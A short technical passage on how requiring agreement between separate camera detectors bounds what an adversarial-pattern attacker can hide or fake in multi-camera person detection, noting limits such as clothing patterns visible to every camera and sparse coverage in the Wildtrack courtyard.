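Separate detectors allow a simple guarantee based on the number of cameras. Suppose the system reports a person whenever at least two cameras detect them at the same place. If four cameras would detect someone without an attack, an attacker who can alter any two of those views cannot hide them with any pattern. An attacker who can alter only one view also cannot create a false person where the unaltered cameras detect nobody. But the guarantee depends on limiting how many cameras the attacker can affect, and a pattern on clothing can affect every camera that sees it. The example also assumes four cameras,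 while the average spot in the Wildtrack courtyard is in range of fewer.
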